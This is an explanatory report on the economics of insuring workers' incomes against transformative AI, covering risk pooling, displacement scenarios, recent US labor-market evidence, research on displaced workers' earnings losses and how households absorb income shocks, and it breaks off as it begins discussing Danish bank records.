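# Insuring Workers' Incomes Against Transformative AI

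## What is the risk, and what would insuring against it mean?

Labor income is the wages, salaries and self-employment earnings people receive for working. Most working people live on it, and their future earnings are their largest asset. Families insure their houses and cars, but almost nobody has insurance against a lasting fall in pay. Economists have studied this gap for decades, mostly by looking at factory closures, recessions and foreign trade. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy far more deeply than recent technologies have, makes the gap more pressing. It could quickly and permanently cut many people's pay, and might replace most human labor.

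We can treat future earnings as an asset and put a price on them. A dollar due next year is worth about 97 cents today if money earns 3%, because 97 cents invested now grows to about a dollar by then. Economists call this discounting. At that rate, the future earnings of a 25-year-old who will make $60,000 a year for 40 years are worth about $1.39 million today. At 50, with 15 years left at the same salary, they are worth about $716,000. A worker cannot sell this asset or split it among many employers and occupations, the way an investor splits savings among many companies, so its whole value usually depends on one job in one trade.

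### One worker's loss

Suppose a 50-year-old worker earns $60,000 a year and plans to retire at 65. The employer abolishes the position, making this person a displaced worker, which means someone who loses a job because the employer closes, shrinks or cuts the post. After six months of searching, the worker finds a new job that pays $40,000 a year.

Six months without pay cost $30,000. The new job then pays $20,000 a year less than the old one, and over a remaining career of 15 years (rounding up slightly for the time spent searching) the shortfall comes to $300,000. Discounting shrinks that figure, since much of the loss lies years away:

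$20,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁵) / 0.03 = $20,000 × 11.94 ≈ $239,000

So the worker has lost a third of a $716,000 asset, and most of that loss comes after finding a new job. This estimate is based on the old salary staying flat and the new one never catching up. Raises in the old job would make the loss larger, and a gradual recovery in pay would make it smaller.

Economists call any unexpected change in earnings a labor income shock, and they distinguish two kinds. A transitory shock fades within months or a few years, like the six months without pay. A permanent shock lowers earnings for the rest of a career, like the drop from $60,000 to $40,000. Savings and credit can cover a transitory shock. A worker who could borrow $30,000 at 3% would repay about $2,500 a year for 15 years, which is unpleasant but possible. Borrowing can't make up for the $239,000 loss, because the worker has lost the income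 that would repay the loan. A household facing a permanent shock must either live on less or receive money from someone else.

### How insurance pools risk

Insurance is one way for workers who lose income to receive money from others. Suppose 10,000 workers each face a 1% chance, in a given year, of the $239,000 loss. On average, 100 of them suffer it, at a total cost of $23.9 million, or $2,390 per worker. If everyone pays $2,390 into a fund, the fund can cover the losses, and each member has replaced a small chance of a large loss with a known payment. The number of claims varies by chance, but in most years it will be between 80 and 120. With a million members, the fund's total claims would rarely differ from the expected cost by more than 2%.

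The arithmetic works only if members' losses are largely independent. Individual risks meet this condition, such as when one firm fails or one manager falls out with the boss. Aggregate risk affects many people at once, as a deep recession does. If a new technology raises everybody's chance of loss from 1% to 10% in the same year, the fund collects $23.9 million but owes $239 million, and recruiting more members increases the shortfall.

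A short formula shows how little shared risk it takes to spoil the pool. Write σ for the standard deviation of one member's loss (a measure of how widely it varies), n for the number of members, and ρ for the correlation between any two members' losses. The variance of the average loss per member is then

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) ρσ²

As membership grows, the first term falls to zero, but the second approaches ρσ². In the example, σ is about $23,800, so even a correlation of 0.01 leaves the average loss with a standard deviation of roughly $2,400, as large as the premium, however many people join. Such a fund needs someone outside the pool to cover the loss: investors who put up capital, future taxpayers, or the people and firms whose incomes rise when wages fall.

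Two further problems affect even a pool of purely individual risks. The first is adverse selection, the tendency of people who know they are at high risk to buy insurance, which raises its price for everyone. Suppose half of the 10,000 workers face a 0.5% chance of loss and half a 1.5% chance, and only the workers know which half they are in. At $2,390, the safer half would pay twice their expected loss. If they drop out, the price has to rise to $3,585, which is fair to the riskier half. The safer half then go without cover they might gladly have bought for $1,195, a fair price for their risk. Where risks differ by many small degrees, each rise in price can drive out the safest of those who remain, and the pool may shrink to very few people. Workers may well know more than any insurer about how much of their work a machine could do, or whether their employer is already testing one.

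Moral hazard is the change in behavior that insurance causes. If a policy made up the whole gap between $60,000 and the new salary, the 50-year-old would have no financial reason to hold out for $50,000 rather than accept $40,000, and little reason to hurry. Insurers usually cover only part of a loss so that the policyholder still gains from reducing it. As a result, the worst-hit people bear much of the loss themselves.

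### Three ways it could go

AI could hurt workers in quite different patterns, and protection that suits one pattern can be nearly useless in another.

Scenario (a) is a temporary rise in job turnover. Firms reorganize around AI, more people than usual lose their jobs in any one year, and most of them find comparable work within months or a few years. The 50-year-old loses the $30,000 and then returns to something near the old salary. These workers need temporary cash and help finding work. Public unemployment insurance roughly fits this need, since it replaces part of a lost wage for a fixed number of weeks or months. If many people claim in the same year, the risk is aggregate, but a government can borrow that year and repay when employment recovers, as it does in this scenario.

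Scenario (b) is a lasting loss of value in particular occupations. The economy still needs workers, but fewer bookkeepers or call-center agents, for example, and skills that took decades to build no longer earn higher pay. The $239,000 figure belongs to this scenario. Unemployment benefits stop when the new job starts, which is when the larger loss, from lower pay, begins. Protection has to be based on the gap between old and new pay over years, or pay for a move into work that holds its value. Pooling can still work, since people in growing occupations have the income to support people in shrinking ones.

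*Workforce in motion*, a study by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) for the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, projects that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It still estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may need to move to other occupations, with a range from six million to 16 million depending on the speed of adoption. Only about one in seven could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, among people with little savings. These projections come from a consultancy's model, and the wide range shows how much they depend on its assumptions, but they describe net job growth alongside millions of stranded workers, which national totals conceal. The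 problem is worse for older workers, because two years of retraining take up more than an eighth of a 50-year-old's remaining career, compared with a twentieth of a 25-year-old's.

Scenario (c) is a lasting fall in the demand for human labor in general, which leaves few or no sheltered occupations to move into. If the 50-year-old never works again, the loss is the whole $716,000. Insurance among workers then breaks down, because the people paying premiums lose income at the same time as the people making claims, and a public scheme funded by payroll taxes loses revenue as payrolls shrink. Support has to come from a source other than wages, such as the ownership of capital or taxes on capital income.

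In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) model an economy in which machines take over a growing share of tasks, and a job keeps its human worker as long as it includes at least one task that only a human can do. In their benchmark case, total labor income and the number of such jobs shrink together as automation advances, so average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or even rise. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate when this might happen or how likely it is. But it implies that insurance triggered by a fall in average wages might never pay out, even if most people had no wage at all.

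A June policy framework for the United States from the AI developer Anthropic (2026) draws a similar line between a temporary shock, which calls for supports that governments later withdraw, and a lasting restructuring, which calls for permanent ones. It adds that some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one, because they tie income more tightly to having a job. The two scenarios look alike at the start. When the layoff notice arrives, neither the worker nor the government can tell whether the old trade will recover. Anyone who wants insurance has to arrange it before knowing which scenario will unfold, and that favors arrangements that can be extended or changed as evidence comes in.

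### What economists expect

The forecasts cover the whole range. Anthropic's framework places Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which forecasts modest growth from higher productivity, at one end. In that case some occupations would suffer, but most workers would face nothing worse than scenario (a). *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, is at the other end. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do essentially any work a person can. In one of the paper's scenarios, economic output doubles while wages collapse.

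Wages can fall while total production rises. A firm will not pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work equally well, so as machines get cheaper, they lower the wage of anyone they can fully replace. This would be an unusual disaster to insure against, because there would be more than enough money to compensate people, but it would belong to the owners of machines, data centers and land.

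Both papers date from 2024, and AI systems have advanced a great deal since, which weakens any forecast based on what the technology could do then. But it is still unclear how fast firms will reorganize, or whether people will keep preferring human teachers and nurses. Opinions outside the models vary just as widely. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, notes that Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt expect AI to add jobs on balance, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described an economy that grows 10% a year with 20% of people out of work. Sperling plans for something in between, in which human work survives but demand for it falls somewhat over the long run.

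### The labor market at the end of 2026

The headline US figures look soft but not alarming. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, largely because about 178,000 people left the labor force. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year earlier. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics sees the report as a sign of strength because he thinks the economy is at or near full employment and has few idle people left to hire. These totals do not identify AI as a cause.

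The clearest signs of an AI effect are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In data through July 2025, the same shortfall was 15%.

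Workers over 25 in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and the study finds no sign of job losses across the economy. The shortfall among young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them and less from layoffs, while base pay has barely changed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people work alongside it.

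Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe these patterns without claiming that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for how educated each occupation's workers are, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it looks larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which repeats the analysis monthly, showed in its October 21 update that the decline among exposed early-career workers was deepening, with muted signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34.

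A second count covers office workers of all ages. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026. They estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would have produced, as Irwin and Brown (2026) reported for Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The missing workers, the two groups write, are "not being hired in the first place." The 1.5 million estimate assumes that the 2005 to 2019 trend would have continued, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the unwinding of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on that assumption,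 but the same factors could have contributed to it.

Other evidence points away from AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to look at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates enter the job market. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had not searched recently raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. According to McKinsey Quarterly, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes novices harder to train. Yale's Budget Lab finds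 no clear effect of AI on the economy as a whole.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to write software and took a warehouse job counts as employed in the household survey but is absent from the payroll data's count of software developers. If this is happening, it is an early and partial form of scenario (b), and the unemployment rate would be a poor way to detect it.

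Job-loss insurance also does not cover this kind of loss. A 23-year-old whom no firm hired has no layoff to report and no earlier wage for a benefit to replace. Anthropic's framework does propose monthly payments for new entrants who cannot find work after a documented search, but only among its measures for unemployment of around 10%. Existing programs would recognize a laid-off 50-year-old's claim at once, but the payroll data show no widespread displacement of experienced workers by AI so far. Estimates of what such a layoff costs over a career therefore have to come from earlier waves of job loss, which had other causes.

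## How much income do displaced workers lose, and for how long?

A layoff costs a worker the difference between what they earn afterward and what the old job would have paid. Economists can't observe what the old job would have paid, so they estimate it from the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs. Suppose a group of workers earned $60,000 a year before their plant closed and $45,000 five years later, while the pay of similar workers elsewhere rose from $60,000 to $66,000. The displaced workers' loss is $21,000 a year, or 35% of their old pay, although their pay fell by only $15,000.

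A firm that dismisses people one at a time may pick its least productive workers, whose pay might have stagnated anyway. Researchers therefore concentrate on mass layoffs, usually defined as a fall of at least 30% in a firm's workforce, when most people leave for reasons unrelated to their own performance. They also tend to study people with several years at the firm. The standard calculation fits an equation of this kind to many years of earnings records:

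earningsᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + error

Here αᵢ is worker i's usual level of earnings, and γₜ is the effect of year t on everyone's pay. Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if the worker lost a job k years before year t, and 0 otherwise. The main result is δₖ, the average gap in earnings k years after the layoff. Negative values of k refer to years before the layoff.

### The size of the loss

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), the model for this research, studied Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, using payroll records from 1974 to 1986 for people with at least six years at their firm. Six years after a mass layoff, these workers still earned 25% less than expected, and the gap had barely narrowed since the third year. Their pay had begun to fall about three years before they left, so using only the last year's pay as a baseline would have made the estimated loss nearly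 50% smaller. People who left firms without mass layoffs caught up to their expected earnings within three to five years.

Pennsylvania was an unusually bad place to lose a job. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) found that displaced workers in Connecticut lost more than 30% of their earnings at first and up to 15% six years later. But the Pennsylvania sample leaves out anyone who went a whole calendar year without a wage, so it misses some of the worst outcomes.

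Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, applied the method to the whole United States, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They followed men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. In the first year, men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less than expected, compared with 25% for those who lost them in an expansion. Ten to twenty years later, the recession group still earned 15% to 20% less than expected, and the expansion group about 10% less.

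The average total loss over 20 years, discounted at 5%, is 1.7 years of the worker's old pay. The loss is 1.4 years when national unemployment is below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years when unemployment is above 8%. The table breaks the losses down by age and sex.

| Who lost the job | Loss in an expansion (years of old pay) | Loss in a recession (years of old pay) | Average share of expected earnings lost |
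|---|---|---|---|
| Men 21–30 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 10% |
| Men 31–40 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 8% |
| Men 41–50 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 16% |
| Men 51–60 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 24% |
| Women 21–50 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 11% |

The totals cover 20 years, except for men in their forties (15 years) and fifties (10 years). Older men lose the largest share of what they could still have expected to earn.

At a 5% discount rate, the 50-year-old whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 loses about $208,000 over 15 years. That is three and a half years of the old pay, and roughly twice the average loss for men in their forties. Such cases are not rare, though. Among Americans who lost long-held jobs between 2007 and 2009, only 49% had work in January 2010, and 36% of those with work earned at least 20% less than before.

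Germany has a stronger safety net and less unequal pay than the United States, but its displaced workers have similar earnings losses. In *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022) matched each displaced man in West Germany with a man in the same broad industry who had similar pay, age, education and years of service. The displaced men earned almost 30% less than their matches at first and 15% less after ten years.

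Earnings losses vary widely elsewhere in Europe. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) compares seven countries using the same method. Five years after a mass layoff, earnings were about 10% lower in Denmark and Sweden and about 30% lower in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Losses in France were close to the Scandinavian figure, and Austria's were between those of the two groups. These figures exclude any benefits workers received.

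Estimates differ partly because studies use different comparison groups. Jacobson and his co-authors compared displaced workers with people who stayed at one firm through 1986, which no worker could have counted on doing. Bertheau and colleagues find that requiring such continuous employment can double the estimated loss. Davis and von Wachter use a milder version of the restriction, and dropping it cuts their estimates by about a quarter, although they argue that the higher figures are closer to the truth. The less restrictive comparison seems more useful for insurance, because a worker who survives one layoff may still lose or leave the job later.

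Displacement also harms workers' health and can reduce their children's later earnings. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched Pennsylvania earnings records to death records and found that death rates among long-serving men rose by up to 100% in the years just after displacement. If the excess lasted for life, it would shorten life expectancy by 1 to 1.5 years. Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case because Pennsylvania's recession was so deep, but studies in Sweden and Norway also found higher mortality in the years after a layoff. The Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* cites Canadian research finding that children who were 11 to 14 when their fathers lost a job earned 9% less than their peers as young adults.

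### Where the loss comes from

At first, much of the loss comes from time without work. In the year after displacement, the German men worked about 95 fewer days than their twins, and those who found jobs earned 8% to 9% less per day. Ten years later, they still worked about 30 fewer days a year, and their daily pay was still about 6% lower. The records show people who had become self-employed or moved abroad as earning nothing, which explains some of the gap in days worked. Excluding people who had dropped out of the records, lower wages account for about two thirds of the long-run loss.

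In southern Europe, joblessness remains a larger problem than lower pay. Five years after losing their jobs, displaced workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about 20 percentage points more likely to be without a job than similar workers, compared with roughly 5 points in Denmark, Sweden and France. Many had left the labor force permanently. Among those who found work, the loss in daily pay ranged from about 4% in Denmark to 17% in Spain.

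Wages fall largely because displaced workers end up at worse-paying employers. Some firms pay the same person more than others would, and economists can measure the difference by following people who change jobs. If workers who move from firm A to firm B typically gain 10%, and those who move the other way lose 10%, then B pays a premium of about 10%. Schmieder and colleagues estimated these premiums across Germany and found that displaced men moved to employers whose premiums were about 6% lower, with little recovery over 15 years. These lower premiums account for most of the men's lost wages. Men displaced from the lowest-paying fifth of employers in the sample had no permanent fall in wages.

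The same factor explains about 35% of the wage loss in Spain and nearly all of it in Portugal. Schmieder and his co-authors acknowledge that it explains less of the loss in research on Washington State. Still, the German result means workers can lose a good deal of pay while their skills keep their full value. Retraining would not restore the part of their pay that came from working at a high-paying firm.

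Displaced workers who are out of work longer tend to lose more in wages. German men who immediately found a new job took a pay cut of about 5%, most of which faded. Those who were out of work for one to three months took a cut of about 10%, and their pay was still about 6% lower after five years. People with poor job prospects take longer to find work, so the delay may not cause all of the difference.

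Skills tied to a particular kind of work matter as well. Displaced manufacturing workers in Pennsylvania who found another manufacturing job earned 18% to 20% less than expected six years later, whether or not they stayed in the same narrow industry, while those who left manufacturing earned 38% less than expected. The economist Sarah Bana compared American workers displaced from different occupations in the same state and year. Those from shrinking occupations were out of work longer and earned less once they found a job.

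### When technology changes the work

These causes combine when technology changes what an occupation requires. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation's requirements for computer and software skills rose between 2007 and 2017, and matched this to a national survey of displaced workers. Earnings fell most for workers who lost jobs in the occupations where these requirements rose fastest.

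According to Braxton and Taska's summary, workers who switched out of the most exposed occupations drive the result. A laid-off drafter, for example, might find that every opening now requires unfamiliar design software and take lower-paid clerical work that uses older skills. The workers in the survey lost their jobs for various reasons, so the 45% shows how much technology can worsen a layoff it did not cause.

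Goldman Sachs economists studied technology-driven job loss more directly, following more than 20,000 Americans in two generations and identifying the occupations with the steepest technology-driven declines in each decade since 1980 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*). Workers who lost jobs in those occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their pay fell by over 3% more. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

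Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the rest, because they changed occupations more readily. The Goldman team infers the cause of a layoff from the worker's occupation, so some of these workers probably lost their jobs for other reasons.

Technology can also cut pay in occupations that are growing. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of breakthrough patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They classed a patent as labor-saving for an occupation if it resembled the routine tasks, and as labor-augmenting if it resembled the non-routine tasks. They followed American workers' earnings between 1978 and 2016. Moving from the median to the 90th percentile of exposure to labor-saving patents lowered a worker's earnings over the next five years by 2.2% to 2.9%. For comparison, average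 five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points in the Great Recession.

These percentages are averages over everyone in the exposed jobs, including people who were barely affected. Job losses accompanied by large pay cuts account for more than half of the labor-saving effect. Workers lost about equally regardless of age or whether they had a college degree.

Labor-augmenting patents raised employment and the total wage bill in the jobs they affected, but workers already in those jobs earned 1% to 1.7% less over five years. Those in the top 5% of pay for their occupation and industry lost 4.6%. New entrants earned 2.4% to 4.1% more relative to similar incumbents. Kogan and colleagues take this as a sign that pay differences within a job come at least partly from skills tied to a particular generation of tools. Average pay in an occupation can therefore hold steady while its highest-paid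 workers lose income.

Research on individual firms that automate comes mostly from Europe. Kogan and his co-authors report that Anders Humlum's study of robots and work by James Bessen's team, whose *Automatic Reaction* covers Dutch firms, found losses for production workers, especially older ones. They also cite a contrasting study by Wolfgang Dauth and others, which found that existing workers gained and new entrants lost.

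Foreign competition is another lasting change that hits particular kinds of work. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, note that Chinese imports hurt American workers more than many economists had expected. Their sample covers 76,500 people who left about 1,000 firms that had sought federal help because of trade. Those laid off just before turning 50 earned a total of $68,630 on average over the next four years. The study's other figures imply that this was less than 40% of what they would have earned over four years at their earlier pay.

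That is far worse than the national averages, for several reasons. These workers were older and less educated than most displaced Americans and had been at their firms longer, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024). They were laid off between 2007 and 2014, when jobs were scarce for much of the time. The researchers also counted as displaced only people without work in the following quarter, which leaves out those who found a new job quickly.

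### How far the record applies to AI

No one can yet know how much income workers lose in the ten years after a layoff caused by AI, since ChatGPT appeared only four years ago. Most research so far compares occupations' exposure to AI with their employment, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes, and does not follow individual workers after a layoff. The California Policy Lab plans to measure whether workers displaced by AI find new jobs with comparable earnings, as part of its *AI and the Future of Work* project.

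Workers displaced by AI could lose less than the headline figures. The classic studies cover long-serving workers at large firms that cut much of their workforce at once. Many other layoffs do little lasting damage to earnings, and the effect may be closer to that when a firm uses AI to cut a few jobs at a time. Losses also tend to be smaller when unemployment is low. Davis and von Wachter found an average loss of about 1.1 years' pay for workers displaced when unemployment was below 5%, and the US rate is now below 5%.

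But almost everyone in these studies entered a labor market that was otherwise intact. Bertheau and colleagues find that mass layoffs, as they define them, hit only about 2% of workers a year in most of the countries they study. The other 98% kept spending, and their employers kept hiring. Recessions are the closest historical examples of a labor market without that support. In the American data, the loss rises from 1.6 years' pay for workers laid off when unemployment is 5% to 2.5 years' pay when it is 9%. Extrapolating linearly to 20% unemployment gives a loss of about five years' pay, but unemployment never came close to 20% in the sample, and each recession eventually ended.

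The method compares displaced workers with others, so any fall in pay that everybody shares goes into γₜ and is left out of the estimated loss. Jacobson and his co-authors found a small version of this effect. Their estimated losses were about 20% smaller when they compared displaced workers with colleagues who survived the same mass layoff, because the survivors' pay had also fallen behind. If AI lowered wages across the economy, the measured loss from displacement could shrink while everyone became poorer.

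The displaced workers Braxton and Taska describe moved down to occupations that still used their old skills, but AI may also weaken this fallback. If AI could do both the original job and the clerical work below it, displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move into, and their income losses would come less from lower pay and more from not working at all.

These estimates leave out people who are never hired, and job-loss insurance does not cover them either. Some clues about them come from evidence that people who start work in a recession earn less for years afterwards, which Huckfeldt links to the cost of job loss in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*. He argues that employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards in bad times, which shuts out both laid-off workers and beginners.

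The Goldman finding that younger workers recover better and the gains that Kogan and colleagues report for new entrants both cover only people who had been hired. They are therefore weak evidence about a 23-year-old who cannot get a first job in an AI-exposed occupation, which is where payroll records currently show the clearest damage.

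## How far can households protect themselves?

When a worker loses $20,000 a year in pay, the family can cut its spending by less than that, because it can draw on savings, borrow or rely on a second wage, and it pays less tax. Economists use "pass-through" to mean the share of an income change that shows up in spending. With a pass-through of 0.25, a 20% fall in income lowers spending by 5%.

### Why a lasting loss is harder to absorb

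The standard theory of how people spread their spending over time is the permanent income hypothesis. It holds that people base their spending on what they can expect to afford over the rest of their lives, and pay little attention to any single year's income. In the strictest version, everyone can save and borrow at the same interest rate and wants to spend the same amount every year. Kaplan and Violante (2010) set out the rule that follows:

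change in yearly spending = permanent shock + χ × transitory shock

χ = r/(1 + r) × 1/(1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴺ)

Here r is the interest rate and N is the number of years the person has left to live. A permanent shock reduces spending by its full amount. Someone who will earn $20,000 less every year must spend $20,000 less every year, because there will be no better year to borrow against. A transitory shock has a smaller effect because the person can spread it over many years. With 35 years left and interest at 3%, χ is about 0.045, so a one-off loss of $30,000 lowers yearly spending by about $1,360. With only five years left, χ is 0.21 and the cut is nearly $6,400.

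The strict rule treats a permanent loss as lasting until death, but wages stop at retirement anyway. If the 50-year-old whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 lives to 85 and gets the same pension as before, spreading the $239,000 loss over 35 years means spending about $11,100 less each year. The other $8,900 of the yearly gap comes out of savings, so the worker reaches 65 with about $165,000 less than planned. Workers can do this only if they would otherwise have had at least $165,000 by then.

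### How much of a lasting loss reaches spending

To see how far American families depart from the strict rule, Blundell, Pistaferri and Preston (2008), in *Consumption Inequality and Partial Insurance*, estimated an equation that lets both kinds of shock pass through in part:

Δc = φζ + ψε + ξ

Δc is the growth in a family's spending on nondurable goods and services, such as food, fuel and clothing. ζ is a permanent shock to its income, ε is a transitory one, and ξ covers everything else that changes spending, such as changing tastes. All four are in logarithms, so small changes are close to percentage changes. φ is the share of a permanent shock that passes through to spending, from 0 if the family is completely insured to 1 if the shock passes through in full. ψ is the same share for transitory shocks.

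No survey records which part of a pay cut is permanent, but the pattern of income over several years gives it away. Suppose one family's income falls from 100 to 80 and stays there. Its income changes in the year before the fall, the year itself and the year after are 0, −20 and 0, which add up to −20. Another family's income drops to 80 for a single year and then recovers, so its changes are 0, −20 and +20, which add up to zero. Adding three neighboring changes therefore cancels out temporary dips. Comparing spending growth with that sum gives φ:

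φ = cov(Δcₜ, Δyₜ₋₁ + Δyₜ + Δyₜ₊₁) / cov(Δyₜ, Δyₜ₋₁ + Δyₜ + Δyₜ₊₁)

Here cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities move together, and Δy is income growth. The estimate of ψ relies on income usually rising the year after a temporary dip. If spending falls just before that rise, families are cutting back in response to temporary losses.

The method needs records of income and spending for the same families over many years, and no American survey of the period had both. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics followed the same families but asked about little spending other than food. The Consumer Expenditure Survey covered spending in detail but did not follow families for long. Blundell and his co-authors used the second survey to work out how food spending relates to total nondurable spending, and then estimated total spending for the families in the first. They studied married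 couples with husbands aged 30 to 65, using data from 1978 to 1992, and obtained these results:

| Income measure | Pass-through of permanent shocks (φ) | Pass-through of transitory shocks (ψ) |
|---|---|---|
| Family income after taxes and benefits | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Family earnings before taxes and benefits | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Husband's earnings alone | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Families absorbed transitory shocks almost completely, as the theory predicts. Permanent shocks to net income passed through to consumption at a rate of 0.64, well below 1. The figures in the next two rows are lower because some protection acts before a loss reaches net income. Taxes fall and benefits rise when earnings drop, which halves the pass-through, and a wife's earnings reduce it further. Part of that last reduction is arithmetic, because a husband's pay is only part of the family's income, so a 20% cut in his pay lowers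 the total by less than 20%.

If a family's net income falls permanently by 20%, its spending falls by about 13%, with a statistical margin of error from roughly 10% to 17%. The right coefficient is 0.64 because net income already reflects taxes, benefits and any second wage. If the same fall lasted a year, spending would drop by about 1%. Using 0.22 would wrongly suggest a permanent cut of less than 5%, because that coefficient applies to a fall in the husband's earnings before taxes, benefits or a second wage offset any of it.

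Families differed widely from this average. Among those without a college education, φ was 0.94, so the 20% fall in income would cut their spending by 19%. Among college-educated families it was 0.42, so the cut would be about 9%. Among the poorest fifth of families by initial wealth, the pass-through was 0.29 even for transitory shocks. These figures cover only couples who stayed married, so they leave out divorced and single people, who have no second wage to fall back on.

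Some of the apparent insurance could be foresight. If people know that a pay cut is coming, they may reduce their spending before it happens, and the method would then understate their response. Blundell and colleagues tested whether spending growth predicted later income changes and found no evidence that it did. Job loss may be an exception. *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (Hendren 2017) found that food spending fell 2.7% in the one to two years before people became unemployed, although their incomes had not yet changed.

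### What savings can do on their own

Savings protect against a permanent loss only if they are large compared with future earnings. For a family that relies on savings alone, the pass-through φ is roughly its future earnings divided by the sum of its future earnings and financial wealth. For a 50-year-old with $716,000 of future earnings and $150,000 of savings, this ratio is 0.83. Simulations by Blundell and others give about 0.8 for families 20 years from retirement. The measured pass-through was 0.64, so families seemed to have some protection beyond their savings.

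Kaplan and Violante tested this with a simulated economy of 50,000 households. Each household works from age 25 to 60, dies by 95, earns 3% on its savings and can protect itself only by saving or borrowing. Kaplan and Violante then applied the estimation method to the simulated records as if they were survey data. By this measure, households shielded their spending from 22% of permanent income shocks when they could borrow freely and 7% when they could not borrow at all, compared with 36% for real American families. For transitory shocks, the figure was 94% for simulated households that could borrow and 95% for real families.

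Kaplan and Violante created the shocks themselves, so they could check the method's estimates against the true values. The true share of permanent shocks that households kept from affecting their spending was 23% in both versions of the economy, so the method understates insurance when borrowing is restricted. Real families may therefore have insured more than 36% of permanent shocks. With savings alone, a permanent 20% fall in income would lower spending by about 16%, compared with the 13% that the survey data imply.

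One explanation for the gap is that many "permanent" shocks slowly fade. Kaplan and Violante found that savings alone could match the measured 36% if shocks shrank by between 3% and 7% a year, which leaves roughly half to three quarters of a loss after ten years. The losses of displaced German men fell from almost 30% of earnings to 15% over a decade, which fits the faster end of that range. Savings would protect households less than these averages suggest if a loss never faded, or if it grew as AI took on more tasks.

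Later estimates differ a good deal. Blundell and his co-authors report that Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante found a similar response to permanent shocks in men's earnings. *How Much Consumption Insurance in the U.S.?* (2017) splits the families in the Panel Study into two groups. In households headed by the original male members and their sons, income shocks were highly persistent, and permanent ones passed almost fully into spending. In households headed by men who had married the original members' daughters, shocks faded much sooner and families had far more insurance. The average of 0.64 may therefore describe neither group well.

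In a theoretical model, Wang, Wang and Yang find that large, sudden drops in earnings do much more harm than a stream of small changes. Survey estimates average over the ordinary ups and downs of family income, so they could understate the harm when someone's pay suddenly falls by a third.

### Which buffers families use

Bank records show where households get money after a layoff. *How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?* (Andersen, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) linked the accounts of 10,002 customers of Denmark's largest bank who lost a job between 2010 and 2015 to tax and payroll records. The study followed each household from 18 months before the job loss until two years after it, and kept people in the sample when they found new work.

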